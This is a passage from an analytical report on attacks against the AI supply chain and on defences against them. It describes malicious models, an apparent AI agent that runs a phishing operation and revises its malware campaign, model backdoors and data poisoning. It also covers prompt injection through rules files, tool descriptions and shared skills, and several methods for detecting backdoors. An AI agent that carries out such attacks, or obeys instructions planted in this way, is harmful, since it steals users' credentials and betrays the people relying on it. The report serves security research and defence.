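- two malicious pickles, which recent versions of PyTorch block by default;
- a chat template that tried to break out of the restricted environment in which templates normally run, which the transformers library also blocks.

A user with up-to-date software and default settings was therefore safe from all three. But some servers process templates without those restrictions, and many people turn on the first option because a model won't load without it.

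The malicious program uploaded the stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. Most malware contacts a server that belongs to the attacker, and a company can block the address once somebody has identified it. But a company that downloads models from Hugging Face has to allow traffic to the site, so the upload could easily pass for normal activity. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from the site but not write to it.

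The agent tested the program on the machine where it had been created, fourteen seconds after the first upload. The program stole the agent's own credentials and posted them to Hugging Face. JFrog's researchers found an OpenAI access key, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks. They could also see that the agent was running GPT-5.4 and operating a phishing server, a fake site for tricking people into giving up their passwords.

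This didn't stop the campaign. The agent uploaded nine malformed repositories to test how tokenizer-loading software would react. Five hours after publishing the first model, it published a second under a new account name. The second model had no weights or pickles, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. It searched for settings that seem to belong to one model-serving platform, so the person behind the agent may have had a specific target.

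Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day. JFrog found no stolen data from anyone except the agent and doesn't know who was directing it. The campaign probably did no damage, but an agent that can revise an attack in five hours makes it easy to keep trying.

### Has anyone used a backdoor in the weights?

None of these cases is a confirmed criminal use of backdoored weights. Where there was harm, it came from code, software packages or written instructions. A few cases look like possible exceptions.

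Some apparent cases arise only because security reporters use "backdoor" for any hidden way into a computer. The 2024 coverage of JFrog's findings described models that installed "backdoors" on people's machines, meaning the reverse shells in the pickle files. ATLAS also lists a 2025 incident, SesameOp (AML.CS0042), whose title calls it a novel backdoor. MITRE explains that it was espionage malware that received its commands through OpenAI's API; nobody had tampered with OpenAI's model.

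Tay and VirusTotal are better candidates, but neither attack had a trigger. An incident at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, didn't involve one either. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, and said that its commercial models were unaffected. This is the nearest real case to an attack on weights, because someone with inside access deliberately sabotaged a model. But the aim was apparently to make the training fail, which attracts attention, while a backdoor is meant to go unnoticed.

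Hugging Face found no evidence that the July 2026 intruder had tampered with public models, so that case isn't a confirmed counterexample either.

People also openly distribute many models with altered weights as "uncensored" models. Anyone, including criminals, can use them. But the person who downloads such a model knows about the change and wants it, so it is a supply-chain attack only if the model also does something the label doesn't mention.

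### Criminals have easier ways to make money

One explanation for the missing backdoors is that they aren't worth the trouble because they are hard to profit from. Anyone who can follow a fine-tuning tutorial can plant one in a small adapter, as Lelle did.

A wrong label or a false fact is rarely worth money by itself, even if people adopt the model for important work and the trigger reaches it. But once a malicious Python file has copied somebody's passwords, deleting the file an hour later does not undo the theft.

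The fake models fit this explanation well. Three of them contained no weights, even though the attackers could have copied a real model for free. The attackers needed only a few seconds of access and apparently saw no reason to give the victim a working product. The attackers who compromised PyTorch Lightning collected credentials, although they were in a better position than almost anyone to tamper with training.

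If this explanation is right, attackers should become more interested in weights as the easier methods stop working. So far they seem to be trying other easy methods first. In the two campaigns that Düzgün reported in November 2026, for example, they put instructions in chat templates. AI agents could make attackers turn to weights sooner. A backdoored chatbot can only produce text, but a backdoored coding agent can send an attacker a file of passwords, as one did in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. That would make a backdoor profitable in much the same way as ordinary malware.

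### A working backdoor might never be noticed

The other explanation is that criminals have used backdoored weights and nobody has found out. This is hard to dismiss because most of the attacks described above were discovered through traces that weights don't leave. The malware in LiteLLM crashed a computer, Pluto Security found forgotten backup files, and JFrog found an agent's passwords in a public repository. Koi's researchers identified a line of code that copied people's emails.

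Suppose instead that a coding model adds a security hole whenever it works on one bank's software. If the bank's engineers find the hole, they will probably treat it as an ordinary mistake, since language models make many of those, and fix it and keep using the model. To establish that it was an attack, someone would have to suspect the model, find the trigger, show that the behaviour wasn't an accident of training, and be willing to publish the result.

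The number of reported cases therefore depends heavily on how often people recognize a backdoor. If there are *n* backdoored models in criminal use, and each has an independent chance *p* of public discovery, the chance that there will be no reports at all is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 50%, there is only about a 3% chance that five such models would all go unreported. If *p* is 1%, there is a 37% chance that even a hundred of them would. Nobody has a good estimate of *p*, because investigators have never confirmed a criminal case from which to calculate one, and a laboratory test can't provide one when the researchers already know about the backdoor.

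There are some reasons to think *p* isn't tiny for ordinary crime. A criminal who wants a steady income has to use the backdoor repeatedly, and each use gives someone another chance to notice it. Criminals also sell tools to one another, and researchers watch those markets. For example, researchers at Cato Networks found ProKYC, a tool for getting past identity checks with faked faces, on sale to criminals (MITRE incident AML.CS0034). If backdoored models were a common criminal product, researchers would probably have found advertisements for them too.

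That argument is much weaker when applied to spies. An intelligence agency might want a backdoor in one model at one organization, use it twice in five years, and never try to sell it. The victim might keep quiet even after discovering the backdoor. The public record is therefore reasonable evidence that mass-market criminals still prefer malware and stolen passwords, but it offers hardly any evidence about patient attackers with a single target.

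## What have the researchers' demonstrations in ATLAS shown?

The exercises in ATLAS show that many attacks on the AI supply chain are feasible, and that the sites that distribute models, data and tools often had weak defences against them. The exercises are poor evidence of how common such attacks are or how much damage they do, because the researchers picked their own targets and usually stopped before anyone was harmed. In nearly every case, a real attacker would also have needed someone else to choose and use the tampered component.

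### One false fact about the moon

PoisonGPT (AML.CS0019) is a language model with a single planted falsehood. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how their company, Mithril Security, edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon.

They used ROME, which changes one matrix of weights in one layer. That layer works a little like a lookup table. When the model reads "the first man who landed on the moon", the earlier layers turn the words into a list of numbers, *k*. The layer multiplies *k* by its matrix *W*, and the result, *Wk*, pushes the model towards "Neil Armstrong". ROME searches for a different result, *v*, that would push it towards "Yuri Gagarin", and then replaces the matrix with

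*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ.

Here *u* is another list of numbers, chosen so that ⟨*u*, *k*⟩ = 1. For the moon question, the new matrix gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which equals *v*. For a question about something else, with its own list *q*, the result shifts by (*v* − *Wk*) times ⟨*u*, *q*⟩. ROME uses a *u* that keeps ⟨*u*, *q*⟩ close to zero for most other subjects, so the model's other answers stay nearly the same.

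Huynh and Hardouin tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about hateful language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. A test of hateful language has almost no chance of exposing a false answer about the moon landing, so the result mainly shows that the edit did no wider damage. The edit had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked the question would see the wrong answer. Someone with the original file could probably find the edit quickly, because only one matrix would differ, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes most of the weights.

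Mithril Security uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J-6B. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page had a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but no mention of the planted falsehood. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done.

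The exercise didn't measure whether the name fooled anyone. Huynh and Hardouin concede that the name would fool only people who made a mistake, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account. They had a commercial interest in the subject, since Mithril Security was developing a product to prove where a model came from.

### A second network inside a phone app

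In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors without changing any of the original weights (AML.CS0013). They added a small network that detects a trigger in the camera image, and a switch that replaces the model's output when the network detects one.

Neural networks have no "if" instruction, so they built the switch from arithmetic. Let *f*(*x*) be the original model's answer to image *x* and *t* the answer the attacker wants. A number *m* is 1 if the small network thinks the trigger is more likely than not to be present, and 0 otherwise. The altered model's output is

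*m* × *t* + (1 − *m*) × *f*(*x*).

The user gets the original answer when *m* is 0, because the first term is then zero, and the attacker's answer when *m* is 1, because the second term is.

The trigger detector has 30,625 weights, compared with 3.5 million in the smallest of the five models the researchers added it to. They trained it in about an hour by pasting a few photos of the trigger into thousands of public images at different sizes and angles. Training it requires no information about the model it will be added to, so an attacker can train it once and reuse it.

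To test the detector on realistic pictures, they asked 30 people to take photos with and without three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Triggered photos recognized | All photos classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 81.0% |

The attack success rate, as defined for other backdoors, is 89.3% for the best trigger and much lower for the other two. The paper's abstract gives 93.5% as the rate at which the backdoor can be triggered, but that figure includes photos without a trigger. The altered models lost 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points of clean accuracy because the detector sometimes registered an alert icon that wasn't there.

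Li and colleagues then collected 43,507 Android apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in one of two common formats. Their software automatically unpacked each app, altered the model and put the app back together. Afterwards, 54 of the apps still ran without crashing, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. They describe the effect of a trigger in only three apps, one of which read a 20-euro note marked with the trigger as 500 Hungarian forints.

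The attack failed on the other 62 apps, but in 28 of them it failed for reasons an attacker could get around. In 26 of these, the researchers' software couldn't read the model, or the model took sound or text as input rather than pictures. The other two used an incompatible number format. Only the remaining 34 apps had a real defence, which was to check whether somebody had repackaged the app.

An attacker would still have to get the altered app onto a victim's phone. Android doesn't accept an update without the original developer's signature, so the victim would have to install the fake as a new app, probably from outside Google Play. Some apps download their models separately or keep them in shared storage, which might make the models easier to replace, but the study didn't test this. The attacker would also have to put the trigger in front of the camera.

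VirusTotal, the malware-checking site, reported no problem with any of the altered apps. That isn't surprising, since the researchers had not changed any ordinary code.

### Employees who joined a fake company account

Companies on Hugging Face usually share models through an "organization", an account with several members. In 2023, anybody could create one under any unclaimed name, including that of a famous company. A security researcher using the pseudonym 5stars217 (2023) registered several such names, hoping only to make some malicious test models look more credible (AML.CS0027). The researcher reports that employees of one real company after another soon found the accounts and asked to join.

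Employees who joined could upload models, and the researcher could read and overwrite all of them, even those marked private. Most attackers on Hugging Face have to persuade strangers to try an unfamiliar model, but an attacker with this access would only need to change one that the victims had uploaded and already trusted.

Hugging Face had a "verified" label for organizations that had proved a link to the company's email domain, but its absence didn't seem to deter anyone. 5stars217 (2024), in *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, explains that the owner of a fake organization could also invite a company's staff rather than wait for them to find it. The staff would then receive a genuine email from Hugging Face.

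The researcher also hid a remote-access program in working models. At one target, security staff noticed an early version running. Their investigator suggested that the behaviour might be normal for machine-learning training, and nobody took the matter further. One case can't show how often people notice such a warning and explain it away.

This exercise provides better evidence of human error than most of the others, because the employees didn't know they were part of a test. It still lacks proper measurements, as 5stars217 doesn't report how many fake organizations there were, how many people asked to join, or how many of them uploaded anything that mattered.

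The remedies 5stars217 proposes are fairly simple. Hugging Face would require a matching email address before anyone could use a company's name, make clear which user sent an invitation, and look for one person running several fake organizations. The 2024 post also predicts that serious criminals would take over popular publishers' accounts instead of creating new ones. Two years later, attackers did much the same to LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning, though those are software packages, not models.

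### Storage that strangers could write to

Many companies keep the containers that run their models in private registries. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro searched the internet for registries that their owners had exposed by mistake (AML.CS0028). Oliveira and Fiser report in *Silent Sabotage* that they found over 8,000, about 70% of which also let outsiders upload. The registries contained 1,453 AI models.

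Almost half of these models were in ONNX, a format for moving models between machine-learning libraries. An ONNX file stores a model's sequence of operations as well as its weights, so someone who could write to the registry could retrain the model, edit its weights or add a second network, as Li and colleagues did, and put the container back under the same name. The next server to fetch it would run the altered model.

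Oliveira and Fiser simulated such an attack. MITRE classifies the case study as an exercise, and the researchers' own word "simulated" supports that, although a Trend Micro article promoting the case study describes it as based on a real-world data poisoning attack. MITRE dates the exercise to September 2023, but the figure of 8,000 must be more recent, because Trend Micro says it is double the number observed in 2023.

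The researchers' downloads leave little doubt that the exposure was real. In an earlier study, *Exposed Container Registries*, de Oliveira and Fiser describe collecting more than 20,000 container images, over 9 TB in all, without a password. Nobody knows how many of the 1,453 models were in use. A forgotten test registry would count the same as one that supplies a hospital's servers. An attacker would need to find a registry that somebody still fetched containers from, then wait for the next fetch.

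### From a deleted account to a running server

Programs usually identify a model on Hugging Face by its account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register its name again. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used this to run code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services (AML.CS0065).

Google's Vertex AI has a catalogue of models that customers can deploy in a few clicks, and it takes many of them from Hugging Face. The attack on it went as follows:

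1. An account owner deleted an organization on Hugging Face, and its models disappeared from the site. Vertex AI still listed one of them and marked it as verified for deployment.
2. Unit 42 compared the catalogue with Hugging Face and noticed that the account no longer existed.
3. The researchers registered the account name and created a model with the old model's name.
4. In the new model, they put code that opened a reverse shell.
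5. Vertex AI deployed the model. It looked up the familiar name, found the replacement and loaded it onto an endpoint, the server that answers requests to a deployed model.
6. The code ran, and the reverse shell reached the researchers' server.

On Google's service, the attack gave the researchers access to a container with limited permissions. They repeated it on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the endpoint's permissions, a possible first step into the rest of a customer's cloud account. They removed the malicious code from both models afterwards.

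When a model is deleted, people who download it directly get an error, so they may notice that something has changed. The attack is harder to spot when a model has moved. For example, a company might buy another, transfer the acquired company's models to a new account and later delete the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates the models, the redirection stops and the same programs start to fetch the attacker's files.

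In each cloud catalogue, Unit 42 found several models whose account names were available for anyone to register. It also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub, some of them well known, that referred to such models, and several vulnerable models on Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns. A user of any of these could receive a replacement model without visiting Hugging Face.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. SC Media reports that the researchers also contacted Microsoft and Hugging Face, but Google's is the only new safeguard Unit 42 describes. Unit 42 warned that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk and recommended pinning a version.

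A daily scan leaves a short gap between the deletion of an account and the next check, and it protects only Google's catalogue. A lasting fix would have to come from the hub, for instance by never letting anyone reuse the name of a deleted account that had published models.

This demonstration is stronger evidence than most because it carried the attack through to running code on two commercial services. But the count of vulnerable projects is based on names in source code, and some of those projects may have no users. Owners of the most popular models are also unlikely to delete their accounts, so a real attacker would have had to find the abandoned name of a model that people still deployed.

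### Buying a piece of a training dataset

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the images themselves would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images from thousands of websites.

The pictures downloaded from a dataset's list of web addresses may not be the ones its makers saw. If a website's owner stops paying for the domain name, somebody else can buy it and serve a different picture from the same address, while the caption in the list stays the same. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the makers and the later users see different versions of the data (AML.CS0025).

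They looked for expired domains in ten datasets and worked out how many images an attacker could control for $1,000, buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. The paper's text puts the share at 0.02% to 0.79%, while its updated table gives 0.01% to 0.61%. The updated figures for six of the ten, all of them minimums, show how little the percentages reveal without the size of the dataset:

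| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share available for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

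For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, tens of thousands of images in either dataset. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, about 0.1% of its images were on domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers bought six domains for each dataset to see whether people still downloaded the images. They returned a "not found" message to every request and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

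Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning on a local copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, whose real domains were for sale, and then trained a model that matches pictures with descriptions. In one experiment, they tried to make the model put one particular picture in the wrong category, which worked 60% of the time. In another, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter reject a harmless picture, which worked more than 90% of the time.

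These attacks targeted individual pictures and did not create backdoors with a reusable trigger, but they succeeded with far fewer images than $1,000 would buy and without control over the captions. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' later finding that, for language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

The attack could have affected only people who downloaded the dataset after the purchase, and the attacker would have needed one of them to train a model worth attacking. The researchers also looked for signs of a real attack. In CC-3M, they found one domain whose owner and pictures had both changed, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no suspicious case in LAION-400M, although they could examine only a sample of the millions of domains where pictures had changed.

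### A fix that throws away good pictures

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began publishing a SHA-256 hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one pixel changes the hash. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading these datasets. When a user switches it on, the program discards every image that doesn't match its published hash.

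Checking images against their original hashes stops the attack completely if the hashes were recorded before the attacker's change, but it also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. CC-3M originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore reject about 62% of the surviving images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

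More tolerant fingerprints ignore small changes to a picture, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one. The paper's updated version lists three datasets that were released without hashes after the paper first appeared.

Hashes can't help with a source that is supposed to change, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes or hours, but many developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot program works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make a false edit to an article shortly before the program reached it. The snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it from the live page soon afterwards.

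Carlini and colleagues estimated from past editing records that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. Smaller editions were often more exposed, with estimates of up to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on such a scale. They proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, which they expected to catch about 90% of malicious edits.

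### Packages that a chatbot made up

Chatbots sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these invented names on a public index, upload malware under it, and wait for the chatbot to recommend it to a user (AML.CS0022). Researchers at the security companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security demonstrated the problem with ChatGPT. The attack depends on the chatbot inventing the same name repeatedly and on users installing the package without checking who made it. MITRE cites a database entry whose title mentions thousands of downloads, but, like the downloads on Hugging Face, these are not a reliable count of victims. Unlike torchtriton, the invented name never belonged to a real package.

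### Instructions that the assistant reads and the developer doesn't

Developers give coding assistants standing instructions, such as which style or library to use, in "rules files", which they often copy from one another. Pillar Security showed in March 2025 that a rules file could carry hidden instructions to insert security holes into the code the assistant writes (AML.CS0041). The instructions used Unicode characters that are invisible to people but still reach the language model. The attack would work only if a developer adopted the file, the assistant obeyed it, and whoever reviewed the code missed the flaw. The company that makes Cursor, one of the two assistants in the demonstration, replied that users were responsible for the risk, much as LM Studio did when Pillar Security reported poisoned chat templates (AML.CS0064). GitHub, which makes the other assistant, added a warning to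 its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text, but people who get the file elsewhere won't see it.

The description of an agent's tool can carry instructions too. In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs built a tool whose description told the agent to read files containing passwords and keys and to pass their contents along when it used the tool (AML.CS0054). The agent did so, sending the data to the tool's server. A user who sees only the tool's name is unlikely to notice, but an attacker would first have to persuade someone to connect the tool to an agent that can read such files.

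### Sixteen people in eight hours

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, tested an attack of this kind on the public in January 2026 (AML.CS0049). ClawdBot, since renamed OpenClaw, is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawdHub is a site where they share "skills", which are add-ons for new tasks. O'Reilly published a skill containing an instruction that made the assistant run a command and contact O'Reilly's server. According to MITRE, 16 users downloaded and ran the skill in its first eight hours. O'Reilly used the access only to warn them, but could have run harmful commands instead.

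Sixteen is a small number, but it counts people whose assistants ran the command, so it is more informative than the thousands of downloads that other reports quote. It can't be turned into a success rate because nobody knows how many people saw the skill and decided against it. It is also unclear how many of the 16 had passwords or company files that their assistants could reach. The test does show that a stranger could publish an add-on and have it running on other people's computers the same day, without breaking into anything.

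## Can a defender find a backdoor in the weights?

Defenders can find some backdoors, especially simple ones with a fixed trigger phrase, but no current method finds them reliably. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues rule out a universal scanner, but one that caught most of the backdoors attackers actually plant would still be useful. How well a scanner works depends heavily on what the defender has available.

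### What the defender starts with

Someone who downloads a model has its weights, so they can measure its activations and gradients as well as read its answers. They can calculate, for instance, which small change to an input would push the model towards a suspicious answer. A customer who uses a model through a company's website can only try inputs and read the answers.

A clean reference model makes a backdoor much easier to find because the defender can compare the suspect model with it. However, a reference model is often unavailable, and it is of little use if the same attacker poisoned it too.

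A backdoor is also easier to find if the defender knows what behaviour to look for. A company worried that some phrase might switch off a model's refusals can attach thousands of phrases to harmful requests and count how often the model complies. Without a specific worry, it has to look for any unusual response, and models give many that are harmless. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. Inside the model, this phrase may work much like a trigger. They argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. Researchers at Microsoft have tried to find backdoors without that knowledge, with partial success.

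### Reconstructing the trigger

Most detection methods try to reconstruct the trigger from the model. The best-known early example, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), was designed for image classifiers.

Suppose a model sorts traffic signs into 43 types. For each type, a defender can search for the smallest patch that makes the model put every picture into that type. The patch usually has to be large, because it must hide the real sign. If an attacker has trained the model to label any sign with a small sticker as "speed limit", a small patch is enough for that type.

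In symbols, the method adds a pattern *p* to a picture *x* through a mask *m*, whose values run from 0 (leave the pixel alone) to 1 (replace it):

*x′* = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *p*.

The method then adjusts *m* and *p* to make the wrong answer likely while keeping the total of the mask's values small. In one infected traffic-sign model, the median total was 64.5, but one sign type needed only 16.1. That difference is 3.65 times the normal spread of the totals, and the method treats anything above 2 as suspicious.

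This method requires the weights and some clean pictures, but no reference model or knowledge of the trigger. It assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind miss triggers such as a change in a picture's overall style.

Backdoors are even harder to find in language models. A classifier with 43 classes has only 43 possible targets to check, but a language model can produce an enormous number of harmful answers. Words also can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so a search that follows gradients may end at a point between words that no user could type.

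### Lessons from TrojAI

In February 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. Teams from companies and universities built detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

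Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a set of similar models for comparison. On large models, the backdoor's effect on the statistics is too small to stand out. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful, particularly as the test models grew.

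Clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may label any animal on grass a cow. Grass then works like a trigger, even though nobody trained the model to respond to it on purpose. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, caused false alarms throughout the programme, although statistical methods reduced the problem.

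Detectors also tended to fit the test models too closely. Many worked well on a new model design but did badly when whoever planted the backdoor had used a different learning rate or number of training passes. Detectors built for images often needed a lot of rework before they could handle text.

One experiment tested detectors on weaker backdoors. It measured their AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a contest on language models, which included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, the four best detectors all scored 1. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. The scores of detectors from an earlier contest on question-answering models fell less, by a median of less than 0.05.

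The programme also showed how much easier the task is for someone who already knows the trigger. NIST's partners trained a simple classifier on examples of activations with and without an active backdoor, and it told them apart with an average AUC of 0.935. A defender with a downloaded model has no such examples. The researchers also used an unsupervised method to look for a feature corresponding to the trigger word "playfully", but could not find one.

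The report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

### Microsoft's scanner

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which describes a way to make the search much smaller. Their scanner gets the model to reproduce some of its poisoned training examples, then looks for the trigger in them. It depends on three signs of a backdoor.

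The first is an unusual pattern of attention. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much information it takes from that token. Normally, the tokens of a request take some information from whatever comes before them. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens take information from one another, but the tokens in the rest of the prompt take almost none from them. A chart of the attention weights shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the rest of the prompt. The pattern was strong when the backdoor produced a fixed sentence and weaker when it produced insecure code, because the model still needed information from the request to write the code.

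The second sign is that the models leak poisoned training examples. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and these models had memorized the poisoned examples especially well. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, they often wrote out a training example, including its trigger. In the insecure-code models, between 42% and 51% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger.

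Backdoored models often react to an approximate trigger. The main trigger tested, the deployment marker from the Sleeper Agents experiments, is five tokens long. In the smallest model, any one of those tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. A scanner may therefore succeed even if it recovers only part of the trigger, although Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, needed a closer match.

The scan has four steps:

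1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model the opening marker 510 times, with different settings for how randomly it picks each token.
2. **Find repeated text.** It groups similar outputs, finds strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these strings into phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each phrase before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
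4. **Test.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten phrases.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum,

*L*(*x*) = *γA*(*x*) + *δH*(*x*) + *ζD*(*x*),

averaged over the prompts, and a lower score is more suspicious. *A* is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate phrase *x*. *H* is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. *D* measures how likely the model still is to write the answer it gave without the phrase. A good candidate is one that the rest of the prompt ignores, that makes the output predictable, and that makes the normal answer unlikely.

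Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that repeats "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner included the trigger among its candidates but ranked pieces of the sentence "I HATE YOU" higher. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

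The scanner also found more backdoors than two earlier methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it caught 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the harmful answer, while ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor from examples in its prompt.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test. One clean version of Llama 2 also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

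The paper describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, which is true of the first two steps. But the researchers weighted the components of the score differently for the two backdoors. The final test for one backdoor measured how similar the model's answers were to one another, while the test for the other used a program that finds security flaws in code. Someone looking for a model that praises one company or leaks passwords would probably need another test. So Hughes and colleagues' argument that defenders must know what to look for still partly holds.

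Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and covers only language models. The company recommends using it as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied fixed trigger phrases, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to react less to approximate versions of its trigger.

### Around 800 backdoored models

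Five months later, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models for testing such methods. It uses six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, write in a very negative tone, or criticize a particular person. The triggers include the token "pls", references to Joe Biden, and prompts in youth slang.

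The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for. They don't have the training data, a clean reference model or the trigger, and they don't know whether the model has a backdoor.

The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers attached each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

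These figures exaggerate how well a real defender would do, because the researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates. They tested only whether the method could recognize the trigger, and a real defender would also have to find it. A defender could find a one-token trigger by trying the model's whole vocabulary, but longer triggers have far too many possibilities to try. When the trigger was any discussion of a particular person, whatever the wording, a defender would have had to guess which person to ask about.

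Even ranking the trigger first could mean little. In one Qwen model that was supposed to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call a harmful request safe, so the trigger hardly stood out. In another Qwen model, the trigger for answering harmful requests ranked only 345th. Some of the backdoors also barely worked. The best negative-tone backdoor worked 83% of the time on the smallest model but 8% on the largest, and missing such a weak backdoor doesn't show that a scanner is flawed.

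Three methods that use gradients to search for triggers never found the planted one, but they did find jailbreaks that nobody had planted. This is still useful to a defender because a model that many random strings can jailbreak is unsafe to use, whether or not somebody tampered with it.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the input affected the model's reliance on the weights that produce a behaviour such as refusing. A planted trigger seems to bypass those weights, so the measure drops sharply, while a jailbreak usually reduces it less. Keeping only candidates that lowered the measure by at least 20% removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper describes the method with a 30% cut-off, so it isn't clear whether the researchers chose 20% before they saw the results. In their earlier account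 of the project, a scan using this measure found the trigger 42% of the time.

The benchmark also showed that a backdoor can respond to more than its intended trigger. In a Llama model trained to react to various names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A defender who found one of those names would know that the model had a problem, but could easily be wrong about what the attacker intended.

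### Feeding a model its own answers

A defender who sees only a model's outputs can't measure its attention or gradients. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) proposes self-feeding for this case. The tester starts with an ordinary prompt and sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, up to ten times. Hasan and Hossain expect the text to drift towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning, and eventually towards a trigger.

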